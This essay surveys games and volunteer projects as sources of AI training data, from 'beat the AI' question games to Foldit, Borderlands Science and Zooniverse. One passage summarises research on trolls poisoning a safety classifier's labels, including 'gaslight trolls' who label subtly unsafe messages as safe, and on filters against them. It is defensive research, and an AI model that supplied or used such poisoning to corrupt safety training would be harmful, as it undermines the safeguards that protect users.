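Wikipedia is a precedent of limited use. Its editors choose their subjects, and someone who enjoys correcting articles about railways may not want to compare 500 pairs of chatbot answers about tax. Wikipedia is also one of the most successful volunteer projects, so it is a poor guide to how a typical new one would do.

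Games also have the problem of outside rewards, since points and rankings are rewards. Players naturally try to win, as ESP Game players did when they typed the most obvious word. Their labels were natural in the sense that Santy and colleagues recommend, but not always informative.

The historical record on using games to motivate contributors is mixed. Santy and colleagues credit the game features of CommonsenseQA 2.0 with improving both participation and data quality. But their example of a lasting data-collection system, reCAPTCHA, relies on compulsion rather than fun. It began in 2008, is still widely used, and asks website visitors to identify words or pictures. Visitors complete it because they cannot reach the page otherwise, and many find it annoying.

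Goodwill can also disappear when contributors dislike how a company uses their work. Santy and colleagues note that some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, changed or deleted their answers to obstruct AI training. Volunteers who will classify galaxies for astronomers may be less willing to help an AI company. Paying them could seem fairer, but promising payment in advance might reduce their enjoyment. Santy and colleagues suggest rewarding people afterwards without telling them beforehand, which fits the result with the surprise certificate. But this can only surprise players once, because they will expect another payment after the first.

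The argument for games is most convincing with tasks that people would do for pleasure anyway, such as solving puzzles or trying to outwit a chatbot. For routine comparisons of long answers, decent pay and a clear explanation are safer until a game does better in a direct test.

### Hours of testing, years of play

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and many gave a reward only once. In the 1970s, the behaviourists Reiss and Sushinsky argued that the long-term effects of rewards could not be judged from a single reward. A regular player may receive thousands of rewards. The points could become part of the fun, or so familiar that players stop noticing them, and a one-hour test cannot show which will happen. New features may also attract attention simply because they are new.

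Experiments also tend to miss people's decisions to start and to leave. Researchers recruit participants, often pay them and may require them to stay until the end, as in the Haifa test. A player at home can switch to another game at any time. The features that attract players may also differ from those that keep them playing. Nielsen and colleagues cite a comparison of Foldit and Eyewire, a game about mapping nerve cells, which concluded that game features were unnecessary for attracting volunteers but helped to keep them engaged.

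Averages are also a problem, because a small core of people usually does most of the work in citizen science. Suppose that 10 of a game's 1,000 players eventually supply 80% of its labels, in equal shares. A new leaderboard makes the other 990 players label 20% more, but three of the ten find it annoying and leave. The total number of labels falls by a fifth. In a one-hour experiment, the leaderboard would look like a success, because 99% of the players would have done more work.

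## Experiments comparing game-made data with ordinary data

A game that keeps its players can supply plenty of data, but a developer also needs to know whether a model learns more from that data than from data collected in the ordinary way. The direct way to find out is to train copies of one model on equal amounts of each kind and compare their scores on the same test. Researchers ran most of these experiments between 2020 and 2022, on models much weaker than today's, so the results are better evidence about how people write data than about how current models learn.

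Most of the experiments use "beat the AI" games or paid versions of them. A player writes an item, such as a question with its answer. A model answers immediately, and the player scores if the model is wrong. Other people then answer the question independently, and the item counts only if they agree with the player. Many organisers also retrain the model on the accepted items, which fixes some of its weaknesses and makes players look for new ones. Researchers call this method adversarial data collection, and they hope that models trained on the items will rely less on superficial clues.

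Other people need to check the answers, because a player can also "beat" a model by recording the wrong answer. Without the check, such mistakes would count as wins, just as failed attacks do when an automatic judge wrongly accepts them.

### CommonsenseQA 2.0

*CommonsenseQA 2.0* (Talmor, Yoran and colleagues, 2022) used such a game to collect yes/no questions about everyday knowledge. Each player saw a topic, such as "playing card", and a linking phrase, such as "is capable of". One player combined them into "A playing card is capable of cutting soft cheese". Players earned 5 points for beating the model, plus 4 for using the topic and 4 for using the phrase. These bonuses let the researchers steer what people wrote about. A failed attempt still earned 3 points. Players lost 3 points if the researchers discarded the question after checking it, and 2 if the final answer differed from their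 own.

The players were Mechanical Turk workers, who received $4.40 for every 300 points. They spent 70% of their turns writing questions and the rest checking other people's. A checker could answer true or false, say they didn't know, or mark the question as bad or sensitive. In 10% of checks, the researchers used questions they had already labelled, and checkers lost a point for answering these wrong. A simple statistical model then chose the final answer, giving more weight to accurate and experienced checkers. Its answers were correct for 92% of the questions it accepted in a test sample. The researchers also retrained the opposing model five times and removed 421 questions that closely matched text in Google's search results.

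Players wrote 144,682 questions, of which the researchers kept 14,343. Of the 2,537 players, 55 wrote more than 85% of the final set. Talmor and colleagues report a cost of 17 cents a question, compared with 33 cents for the first CommonsenseQA, but this saving is doubtful. In an average session, a player wrote 32 questions, beat the model with 12 of them and made 26 checks. At the stated rates, that would earn just under $4 before deductions, or about 12 cents for each question written. The 17 cents is therefore probably the cost per question written, in which case each question kept cost about $1.70.

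The questions were hard for the models of the time. The best model, the 11-billion-parameter Unicorn, answered 70.2% correctly after training on 9,282 questions, when guessing would have scored about 50%. GPT-3, which saw only five examples, scored 52.9%. People scored 94.1% by majority vote. Hard questions are not necessarily good training data, and the researchers did not train a model on ordinary questions for comparison.

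They did compare versions of the game, before and after adding a coloured chart that showed players how often they beat the model and how many of their questions and checks were sound. Players beat the model 26.8% of the time in the ten days before the change and 35% in the ten days after. The chart may well have helped, but the size of its effect is unknown because there was no randomised test that showed the chart to some players and hid it from others over the same days. The rise could also reflect practice, the departure of weaker players or some other change in the game.

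The researchers also began sending players daily notices about their rejected or corrected questions, and introduced the 3-point penalty. Agreement between checkers and players then rose by 4.8 percentage points, but the questions became easier, and Unicorn's accuracy on them rose from 66% to almost 70%. Talmor and colleagues think players had become wary of writing questions that might confuse the checkers. These before-and-after figures are weak evidence for Santy and colleagues' view that the game features improved the data.

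### A randomised test

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran the comparison that CommonsenseQA 2.0 lacked, using paid workers and bonuses instead of a game. They randomly assigned workers to three groups. Everyone wrote five questions about each short Wikipedia passage, marked the answers in the text, and received 75 cents per passage. One group earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the language model BERT. A second group earned the same bonus for fooling another model, ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. In all, 741 people wrote more than 150,000 questions, at a cost of about $50,000.

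The researchers then trained BERT, ELECTRA and a third model, RoBERTa, on equal-sized sets of adversarial and ordinary questions. Training on adversarial questions usually helped the models answer other adversarial questions. On three adversarial test sets from an earlier project, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 6 to 10 percentage points more often if it had trained on questions that fooled BERT.

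Models usually did worse on data from other sources after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Kaushik and colleagues tested them on 12 outside question sets. BERT scored significantly higher after ordinary training on nine of the sets, and the gap was more than 10 points on six of those. On a set of biomedical questions, for example, it scored 35.1% after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. Adversarial training often gave better results on a set called DROP, but other researchers had built DROP adversarially too.

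People trying to fool a model focus on its weak points, which distorts the mix of questions. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so workers avoided them, and a model trained on the workers' questions had few examples involving dates. Some workers treated the passage as a puzzle, for instance by asking for a number one less than the largest in the text. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving workers an ordinary question and asking them to edit it until the model fails, which would keep the mix closer to normal.

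Models also tended to learn more from a random sample of the adversarial group's questions than from only those that had fooled the model, so a game that keeps only the winning items may discard useful data. Wrong answers recorded by workers could explain part of the difference, since checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions. Adding the adversarial questions to 23,100 existing ones, instead of using them alone, narrowed the gap with ordinary data.

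### Many rounds

Kaushik's workers faced a model that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) replied in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that adversarial collection needs many rounds, with retraining after each one. The task was to judge whether a statement follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, three groups of paid workers each wrote 11,000 statements about the same ten passages. One group had no model to fool, another faced a fixed model, and the third faced a model retrained after every round. About 7,000 statements from each group passed checking. The test set consisted of 979 statements that experts had written without a model to fool.

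Ordinary data produced the best model for the first four rounds. Its benefits then levelled off, and adversarial data produced better models. By round 20, the model trained on the third group's data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial statements were more varied and had fewer giveaways. A model that saw the statement without the passage guessed the label correctly 70% of the time for the third group's data and 75% for the ordinary data. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but more ordinary data would probably not have closed the gap.

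This answers only part of Kaushik's objection, because the exam used the same ten passages as the training data. On two outside test sets, all three models did about equally well, and no better than the original model before this training, so many rounds neither helped nor hurt on other material. The comparison is also somewhat weaker than Kaushik's, because Wallace and colleagues do not say in their main text that they assigned workers to the groups at random.

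If players quit after a few rounds, the game will end while ordinary data is still the better choice. The game also gets harder as the model improves. Workers fooled the retrained model less and less often over the rounds, and people playing for fun might not put up with that as the paid workers did.

### Unpaid players in LIGHT

In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020), Shuster, Urbanek and other AI researchers at Facebook collected dialogue from unpaid players of LIGHT, a role-playing game set in a medieval fantasy world. Each player took on a character and talked to another character controlled by a model, with six turns each. A second model gave each of the player's lines stars for how well it suited the character and the conversation, and the game had badges and a leaderboard. The researchers then used the players' lines as demonstrations to train the next version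 of the dialogue model.

The researchers already had 110,877 lines of dialogue from 1,052 paid workers. The game added 230,992 lines from 13,188 unpaid players. Each of these lines cost about a fifth as much as a paid one, counting the advertising for the game but not the work of building it.

Shuster and colleagues compared the data by testing how often models picked the real next line of a conversation from 20 options. A model trained on players' lines was right 83.6% of the time, against 80.6% for one trained on the same number of paid workers' lines. Training on all the players' lines raised accuracy to 86.0%, and combining the two sources raised it to 87.2%. Collecting enough players' lines to reach 80.6% would have cost less than an eighth as much as the paid workers' lines.

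But these test conversations came from the game, so they favoured the players' data. Adding two rounds of players' lines raised accuracy on the game's conversations from 81.6% to 87.6%. On conversations between paid workers, it raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.7%, or from 82.4% to 83.5% in unfamiliar locations.

The researchers also randomly assigned models to conversations and recorded how often players went on to another conversation. Adding game data to the training raised this rate by 1.3 percentage points (±0.7). Using a larger model lowered it by 3.2 points, apparently because players found that model duller, even though it contradicted itself less and stayed on topic more. A developer who chose between model sizes by this rate would have picked the smaller model, which made more mistakes.

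Players also wrote differently from paid workers, averaging 12 words per line instead of 18. They used "stab" 8.5 times as often and "smiles" 12.9 times as often, and wrote less about farming. That style suits a fantasy game but would be a poor fit for training an office assistant. The study can't isolate the effect of unpaid play, because the players were a different group of people and talked to a model instead of to each other. But it shows that a game can cheaply improve a model for use in that game.

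### Helpers and trolls

A public game also attracts people who want to spoil the data. Poor data did little harm in LIGHT, where removing the lowest-scoring conversations made the model slightly worse. Deliberately false labels are more harmful. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, simulated users who each labelled about ten messages as safe or unsafe. A classifier trained on the labels had an error rate of 4% when every user was helpful and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

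The researchers tried to filter out the trolls by training a classifier on part of the data, using it to predict the remaining labels, and looking for disagreements. Removing each label that disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. The best method first removed all labels from users whose labels disagreed with the predictions too often, then removed individual suspicious labels from everyone else, which cut the error rate to 12%. The first step alone left it at 23%, partly because even trolls supplied some good labels. With perfect knowledge of the bad labels, the error rate would have been 8%.

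None of the filters worked against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only subtly unsafe messages and label them all safe. The error rate was 21% without a filter and 28% with the method that had worked best against ordinary trolls. The data contained no correctly labelled subtly unsafe messages, so the filter had little to learn from.

The researchers also tried filtering real conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid raters judged 31% of people's messages to be poor. In a sample of 527 messages, a filter that considered a user's other messages found the bad ones better than one that judged each message alone. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the chatbot, trained on public conversations and feedback with techniques meant to learn from helpful users and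 ignore trolls. People preferred it to the old version, and it gave safer replies in difficult situations.

These filters are riskier for questions of value. They treat frequent disagreement with a model's predictions as a sign of bad faith, and the model learns its predictions mostly from the majority. An honest minority on a moral question could therefore look like trolls. Filtering out that minority would remove the same dissent that rewarding players for agreement discourages.

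### Newer games and missing tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Kaushik's or Wallace's comparison on current language models. The older models learned one narrow task from several thousand examples, whereas developers now use human data to adjust models that already do most tasks well. Adversarial data could be either more useful or less useful in that setting.

For some newer games, researchers have tested only whether the data improves a model at all. *Gamified crowd-sourcing of high-quality data for visual fine-tuning* (Yadav, Tomar and colleagues, 2024) describes a game on the messaging app Telegram that attracted more than 50,000 people within weeks, with cash prizes and the promise of cryptocurrency. Players asked a model questions about pictures and marked its answers right or wrong. Half the pictures were simple, and for these the game sometimes told the model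 to answer wrongly. Players scored only by catching these planted errors, and the game did not reveal which pictures counted. In manual checks, the researchers found no sign that players had learned to recognise the simple pictures.

Staff wrote correct answers to some of the players' questions, and Yadav and colleagues trained the model on 2,683 of them. Its score on other questions from the game rose from 0.147 to at least 0.447, on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved on six of ten standard tests and got worse on four, and most of the changes were small. They did not train a model on ordinary picture questions for comparison, so any set of 2,683 questions might have worked as well. The same doubt applies to the preference data in *GameLabel-10K* (Zhou, 2024). Zhou gave mobile-game players in-game currency for choosing between pairs of AI-generated images, and found that an image generator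 followed instructions better after training on their choices.

The closest recent comparison comes from robotics. In *Adversarial Data Collection*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had operators guide a robot arm as it picked up fruit and put it on a plate. In the adversarial version, a second person moved the objects or changed the instructions partway through. The researchers trained one model on 80 adversarial demonstrations and another on 120 ordinary ones, which gave each a similar amount of video. With fruit placed anywhere on a table of normal height, the model trained on adversarial data succeeded in every trial and the other succeeded in none.

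This gap is very large, but each task had only ten trials, and the ordinary demonstrations always had the fruit near the middle of the table. The model trained on them succeeded in 80–100% of trials when the fruit was there, at the same height. Much of the advantage of the game-made data may therefore have come from varying the fruit's position, which a single operator could do without an opponent.

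## Puzzle games and the solutions players leave behind

A solved puzzle is a demonstration, which a computer can score immediately and a laboratory can sometimes test later. Puzzle games therefore offer some of the best evidence on whether people playing for fun can produce work worth copying. Foldit, a game in which people have folded proteins since 2008, has one of the longest records.

### How Foldit works

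A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape determines what the protein does. The chain tends to settle into the shape with the lowest energy. A program called Rosetta can estimate the energy of a given shape, but even a small protein has too many possible shapes to try them all. Rosetta's developers at the University of Washington asked volunteers to lend their home computers to the search, and a screensaver showed each protein as it folded. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, the head of the laboratory recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say that they could fold the proteins better than the program did. The puzzle game Foldit let them fold the proteins themselves.

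A Foldit player sees a protein in three dimensions and reshapes it with the mouse. The player can pull on part of the chain, freeze other parts or attach virtual rubber bands. Automatic tools then make smaller adjustments. "Wiggle" moves the chain towards lower energy, and "shake" rearranges the side chains that stick out from it. The score updates as the player works. It is Rosetta's energy with the sign reversed, so a lower energy gives a higher score. Most puzzles last a week. Players compete on a leaderboard and can form groups, in which one person may build a rough model and pass it to others to refine.

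Foldit's developers first tested players on ten proteins whose structures were not yet public. Players beat Rosetta's automatic method on five and did about as well on three. The automatic method came closer on the other two, but its answers were basically wrong. In one of the puzzles that players won, two neighbouring strands were in the wrong order. The best player partly unravelled the protein to swap them, which made the score much worse before it got better. The automatic method had tried some partly swapped shapes but dropped them because of their high energy. The steps a player takes can therefore be as useful to learn from as the final structure.

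Players can also save a series of steps as a "recipe" and share it. Researchers followed 721 players who used recipes over three months. The most popular recipe, Blue Fuse, resembled a method that Rosetta's scientists had developed but not yet published. A recipe is an unusually convenient demonstration because it is already a program that a computer can run on new proteins.

Foldit became famous in 2011 for a protein from a monkey virus related to HIV. Scientists had collected X-ray data from crystals of the protein, but they needed an approximate model of it to interpret the data, and every model they tried had failed. *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* (Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues, 2011) reports that players then generated over a million models, one of which led to the solution. Scientists needed the X-ray data, a ground truth independent of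 the game's score, to know which model to trust.

### How players exploited the score

A predicted shape for an existing protein is easier to check than a design for a new one. *Protein design by citizen scientists* (Koepnick, 2019) describes several years of design puzzles in which players had a week to fold a straight chain of 60 to 100 identical amino acids and choose the amino acid at each position. The early winning designs had excellent scores but probably would not have folded properly in a laboratory.

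Some players made one long spiral, or helix, entirely from amino acids that mix well with water. Rosetta calculated a very low energy for it, but the design had no core. Real proteins fold largely because they bury oily amino acids in a core, away from water. The developers added a rule that at least 30% of the amino acids had to be buried. Players then packed the core with the two smallest amino acids, which let the chain sit very close together but did little to hold it in one shape. The developers banned those two from helices and sheets, the regular parts of a protein. They also penalised a third trick, adding bulky amino acids that fitted badly but still gained points from their size.

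Professional designers had not reported these problems because they would never have tried such shapes. Foldit players did not know what a protein was supposed to look like and wanted to win, so they searched for whatever the stand-in score rewarded, as the theory of scoring predicts.

The new rules were crude. They banned two amino acids, including alanine, which natural helices often contain, because the game had to recalculate the score 30 times a second and a ban was quick to check. The developers also gave up a more accurate measure of how deeply each amino acid was buried to keep the scoring fast. The rules worsened the winning designs' Rosetta scores, even as the designs became more realistic.

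The laboratory made 12 of the designs that followed these rules, and 6 folded well. All 12 were bundles of three or four helices, which score highly and are relatively easy to design. In a blog post also called *Protein design by citizen scientists*, Koepnick and Haydon (2019) write that players grew bored with these bundles but had to keep making them to stay on the leaderboard. The developers then limited helices to half of a protein. Players produced designs that looked as good as experts' work, but only 4 of the 37 that the laboratory tested folded well.

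The cause took about two years to find. Players noticed a discrepancy between some of the game's design tools, which led the researchers to an error in Rosetta. The program penalized certain strained bends in the chain too lightly. Professionals had missed the error because they usually built their models from pieces of natural proteins, which rarely contain such bends. The researchers corrected the penalty, restricted the loops that players could use and added tools for building realistic ones. After these changes, 46 of 97 designs folded well. The corrected penalty is now standard in Rosetta.

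Of 146 designs, 56 (38%) worked. The working designs came from 36 players and covered 20 kinds of fold, including one that researchers had never seen in nature. Detailed structures of four of the proteins closely matched the players' models. The results appeared in *Nature* as *De novo protein design by citizen scientists* (2019).

The 38% comes from a carefully chosen sample. *Recent advances in de novo protein design* (Pan and Kortemme, 2021) reports that players made more than ten million models. The researchers picked mainly the top-scoring designs, along with some that players had recommended, and rejected any that a separate program did not predict would fold as intended. The jump from 11% to 47% also followed several changes made at once, so the corrected score may account for only part of it. An AI developer could still learn a lot from how players first revealed what was wrong with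 the score, and how their designs became good demonstrations only after the game's developers had fixed it.

Players' working methods were valuable too. The game saves a player's model every few minutes, so Koepnick could reconstruct how each design developed. Five players who worked together on one successful protein tried more than one path at 17 stages, compared with two in a typical automatic design. Players were also much more willing than the automatic method to accept a temporary drop in score.

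### Players against experts

*Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* (Horowitz, Koepnick and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest among 469 Foldit players, 61 undergraduates, two trained crystallographers and two automatic programs. All had to build a model of the same yeast protein from an electron density map, a three-dimensional image made from X-ray data that shows where the atoms probably are. A team of Foldit players produced the best model.

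Their win has caveats. Foldit forced players to include every part of the protein, even parts too blurred to see, while the crystallographers could leave those out. The players' model fitted the data worse until the researchers removed the parts the best crystallographer had omitted. After that it fitted marginally better and had fewer atoms too close together. Horowitz and colleagues think some of the advantage came from Foldit's software, which accounts for more physical forces than the program the crystallographers used. The contest also covered only one protein, and more than half of the players had practised on similar puzzles.

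When the developers first added density maps to the game, players ignored them because the score did not depend on the maps and players could still win with their usual strategies. Players began to use the maps once the developers gave points for matching them. Similarly, players will probably ignore guidelines for a good chatbot answer if the developer scores something else.

Players did well in a second comparison, which used maps from electron microscopes. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* (Khatib, Desfosses and colleagues, 2019) compared models of four proteins built by players, an expert and several automatic programs. Players finished each model in under 48 hours. Their models were more physically plausible than the expert's, but the expert's usually fitted the maps slightly better. On other proteins, players who started from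 computer predictions got close to the right structure only when they had a map.

### What AI has left for players

Soon afterwards, in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them, which removed most of the need for Foldit's original puzzles. Baker said in the 2020 interview that the game had already moved from prediction to design. Pan and Kortemme describe early neural networks that also designed new proteins, some of which folded in the laboratory, and later programs have made automatic design routine.

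Foldit players still have work to do, much of it repairing old data. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures on which AlphaFold was trained, contains many errors, and automatic correction leaves some of the worst entries in poor condition. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 such structures. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions for each. The researchers ran the automatic correction twice, once on the original model and once on the players' best model. Starting from the players' model gave better overall quality in 43 cases.

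The quality measure, however, covered the geometry of the model, such as whether atoms overlapped, which Foldit's score also strongly rewards. The fit to the experimental data did not clearly improve. It changed significantly in eight cases, improving in four and worsening in four. The researchers therefore added a check that rejects a player's model if it fits the data much worse than the original. The check accepted 42 of the 58. Some of the best solutions came entirely from scripts and automatic tools, so software may be able to take over part of this work too.

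In Drugit, an extension of Foldit, players design small molecules that could become drugs. Scott, Smethurst and colleagues (2025) report in *Drugit* on ten weekly puzzles that ended in January 2022. The target was VHL, a protein that drug designers can use to mark harmful proteins for destruction. Known molecules that bind to VHL are poorly suited to use as pills, so players had to find different ones. The first puzzle's score had no penalty for oily molecules, and players again exploited the gap, making ones that were far too oily. A penalty added the following week corrected this.

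The 160 contributing players designed about 6,500 molecules. Computer filters cut these to 1,073, and further calculations and chemists' judgement reduced them to 19. The chemists altered many of the designs to make them more stable or easier to produce. One molecule convincingly bound to VHL, and a crystal structure showed it sitting in the protein much as the player had intended. The binding was weak, with half of the protein occupied at a concentration of about 180 micromolar, whereas many drugs work at concentrations thousands of times lower. Drugit shows that players can supply a starting point for chemists. Scott and colleagues did not compare the players with an AI program that generates molecules, so it is unclear whether players still add anything that software could not.

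### Borderlands Science

Foldit players spend days on one puzzle and learn some biochemistry, while Borderlands Science, the block puzzle inside the shooter Borderlands 3, requires no scientific knowledge. Sarrazin-Gendron, Ghasemloo Gheidari and colleagues designed it to improve an alignment of about a million genetic sequences from bacteria in the human gut (*Improving microbial phylogeny with citizen science within a mass-market video game*, 2024).

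Aligning sequences means lining up the letters that descend from the same letter in a common ancestor. Bacteria gain and lose letters as they evolve, so an alignment needs gaps in the right places. Biologists can then work out how closely the bacteria are related and draw a family tree.

In the game, each sequence is a column of 4 to 10 coloured bricks, with one colour for each of the four genetic letters. A puzzle has 7 to 20 columns. The player pushes bricks up by inserting yellow gap bricks beneath them, and scores when a brick matches the coloured guide for its row. A complete row earns a bonus. The number of gaps is limited, so the player has to choose carefully where to put them. To move on, the player must beat a target set by a greedy algorithm, which always makes the move that looks best at the time.

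The guides show only the most common letter for each row of the existing alignment, which a program called PASTA made. The score therefore partly rewards agreement with the alignment that players are supposed to correct. This resembles the problem with using a classifier to score its own corrections, but it is less severe because players still decide how each sequence should fit.

More than 4 million people have solved at least one real puzzle, about 90% of those who visited the game's virtual arcade machine. For Phylo, an earlier alignment game from the same research group, the reported share was around 10%. Players produced about 75 million solutions in the first year, an average of 43 per puzzle. The researchers filtered these solutions and treated the ones they kept as votes on where the original alignment was wrong. The votes can be combined because everyone who plays a given puzzle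 has the same bricks, so a computer can count how many players put a gap in each place.

No complete ground truth exists for the alignment, so the researchers built a family tree from each alignment and measured its distance from a reference tree. They used two distance measures, and lower is better on both. The Kendall–Colijn distance compares where the trees place the common ancestor of each pair of sequences, and the triplet distance counts the groups of three sequences that the trees arrange differently.

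| Alignment | Kendall–Colijn distance | Triplet distance (thousands) | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | 2,193 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| PASTA after clean-up | 1,521 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| MUSCLE | 1,772 | 101.4 | 86.1 |
| MAFFT | 1,298 | 80.9 | 66.4 |
| Greedy algorithm | 1,246 | 80.2 | 65.0 |
| Players | 1,115 | 52.2 | 48.4 |

The alignment produced by millions of players came closest on every measure. The greedy algorithm is a more revealing comparison than the standard alignment programs PASTA, MUSCLE and MAFFT because it is so simple. It closed more than half of the combined gap between PASTA and the players. Players' main advantage was in the triplet distance, where the greedy algorithm improved on PASTA only slightly. On another common measure, which adds up how well every pair of sequences matches, the scores were almost the same, with players at 2.17 billion points, the greedy algorithm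 at 2.16 billion and the cleaned-up PASTA alignment at 2.18 billion.

The reference tree came from SEPP, a method that adds new sequences to a large tree that biologists have already made. Similarity to SEPP's tree therefore can't show that the players' tree is better. To compare the two, Sarrazin-Gendron and colleagues tested how well each tree separated the gut bacteria of people who differed in health, diet or habits. The players' tree did better for diabetes, past antibiotic use and how often people brushed their teeth. SEPP's did better for some other important characteristics, including age. Of the variables on which the two trees differed in statistical significance, the players' tree was ahead on 13 and SEPP's on 10. This is close to a draw, so a biologist who already has a good reference tree gains only a little from the players' work.

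### Training models on players' moves

A collection of solutions helps only with the puzzles people have played, but a model that learned how players think could solve new ones. The abstract of *Playing the Data* proposes using solutions from Borderlands Science and Project Discovery, a similar project inside the space game EVE Online, as "noisy demonstrations" for such a model.

In *Game Data to Algorithm Design*, Mutalova (2025) trained several such models. The simplest method was behavioural cloning, the basic form of imitation learning. The model was given a puzzle and learned to predict where players put their gaps. One version treated the puzzle as a picture and another as a string of letters, as a translation program would. Mutalova reports that the approach aligned real biological data better than classical methods.

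Cloning is known to work less well in tasks with many steps, because a mistake can lead to a position that players never reached, where the model has no examples to guide it. If a model makes a sensible move 95% of the time, its chance of making 20 sensible moves in a row is only 36%.

Mutalova also tried generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network produces solutions and a second is trained to distinguish them from players' solutions. The first improves by producing solutions that the second cannot distinguish from a player's. Mutalova compared this with a model trained only to raise its game score, without player data. On a sample puzzle, the imitating model placed its gaps much as players did, while the other model's placements were far more scattered.

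However, checking whether a solution looks like a player's only tests imitation, and players can be wrong. Because the game has a score, Mutalova could separate good solutions from bad by picking out the "Pareto-optimal" ones, for which no other solution scored at least as high with fewer gaps, or higher with the same number. Collecting millions of solutions is much more useful when a computer can select the best few, because a model can then learn from those and ignore clumsy play.

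Eterna, a game about designing RNA, gave its players experimental results as well as a score. RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block. In a typical round, the player starts with a chain made of only one kind, adenine, and changes the blocks until the chain folds into a target shape (Rowles, 2013, *Power to the people*). A laboratory then made some of the designs and told players which had folded correctly. Players used the results to work out rules of thumb, including some about what to avoid. In 2014 Eterna's researchers reported that they had turned the best of these rules into a program, EteRNABot, which outperformed earlier design programs in laboratory tests.

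Members of the same laboratory later trained a model called EternaBrain on 30,477 individual moves from top players. It predicted which building block a player would choose 51% of the time and where the player would put it 34% of the time. Combined with six strategies that players had described in words, it solved 61 of 100 difficult test puzzles, and the strategies were important to that result. When experienced players can explain what they do, asking them may take less effort than recording another million moves.

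### The trouble with Quantum Moves

Quantum Moves shows how researchers can overestimate players. Players of the game used a simulated beam of light to move an atom as fast as possible without making it slosh about. In 2016 its developers reported in *Nature* that players had found solutions where computer methods had failed. Koepnick's 2019 thesis still cited the game as one of the notable successes of citizen science.

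By then the physicist Dries Sels had published a simple algorithm that beat the players. It started with a random movement, made small random changes and kept those that improved the result. The original developers retracted their paper in 2020. The computer methods in the first comparison had been weak, so beating them showed little about human intuition.

A fair test would give an algorithm the same scoring system and tools as the players, and plenty of computing time. Borderlands Science partly meets this standard because its researchers included the greedy algorithm, though a stronger search of the same puzzles might have done better. The 2016 Foldit contest meets it less well because players and crystallographers used different software. The standard also becomes harder to meet every year. Models can now write and test new algorithms themselves, so a finding that players beat the programs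 of 2016 is little help in deciding whether an AI developer should collect players' solutions today.

The same objection applies to any game whose score a computer can calculate. The score makes it easy to find the best players, but it also lets a machine practise without them. Players' solutions are then most useful for starting a search or for showing that the score is wrong.

### Play without a score

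Many tasks that people want AI systems to do have no built-in score. Minecraft, a game in which players build whatever they like from blocks, is convenient for studying such tasks. The BASALT contest, first held in 2021, asked researchers to train agents for four Minecraft tasks, such as building a house in the style of a village or making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. The organisers described each task in words and supplied recordings of people doing it, but no reward function. People then watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and judged which had done better.

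The recordings and judgements later became a public dataset, with nearly 14,000 videos of human players and more than 3,000 comparisons. In the 2022 contest, people still did the tasks much better than the best agents. Agents could learn from recordings how to move around and place blocks, but they had more difficulty learning what the player was trying to achieve.

Recordings of ordinary play are much more plentiful. In 2022 OpenAI paid people to play Minecraft for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their key presses and mouse movements. It trained a model to infer these inputs from the video alone, then used that model to label 70,000 hours of video from the internet. Nvidia's NitroGen, released in December 2025, learned from 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. Its developers chose videos in which streamers show their controller on screen, so that a program could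 read which buttons they pressed. The people in these online videos were playing for themselves or an audience, and nobody had to design a game to collect the data.

Such data can teach an agent to control many games. It is less useful for teaching an agent to do a particular job well, because a recording does not show what the player wanted or whether they succeeded. A player who walks past a cave may have been looking for a different one or may not have seen it.

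Foldit's researchers could accept a million attempts at the virus protein because a test could pick out one that worked. Suppose instead that a developer collects 1,000 answers to a difficult personal question, and only one is outstanding. If judging each answer takes five minutes, finding the best one would take more than 80 hours, and judges might disagree about which it was. Without a quick test, the quality of the average contribution matters much more. Voting also helps less, because 43 essays can't be combined into one the way 43 alignments of the same bricks can.

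Players also need feedback to become good. In a survey of people who had worked on Foldit's design puzzles, 43% of the 324 who replied said that most of their knowledge of proteins came from the game. They had learned from a score that changed with every move and, more slowly, from laboratory results. In a game about writing helpful answers, the only feedback could come from other people's opinions or a reward model trained on those opinions.

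Foldit's method of repairing its score would be easier to transfer. A developer could let players search for answers that a reward model rates highly, have experts examine those answers, and correct the model wherever its ratings and the experts disagree. Foldit needed several rounds of this, including about two years in which few of the harder designs worked, even though laboratory tests could show definitively whether a protein had folded. For written answers, the developer would have to rely on the experts' judgment instead.

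## Zooniverse and the reliability of volunteer labels

The volunteer platform Zooniverse shows each item to several people and compares their answers, because no formula can check whether a blurred photograph shows a jackal. Foldit, by contrast, can score a protein each time a player moves it. Zooniverse grew out of Galaxy Zoo, which in 2007 began asking the public to sort galaxies by shape. According to Zooniverse (2026), hundreds of researchers and millions of volunteers have since used the platform.

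Most Zooniverse projects use few game features. A volunteer looks at an image, answers questions about it and moves on to the next, without an opponent, a story or a prize. This makes the platform a useful comparison for data-collecting games, because it shows how reliable labels can be when people contribute mainly out of interest.

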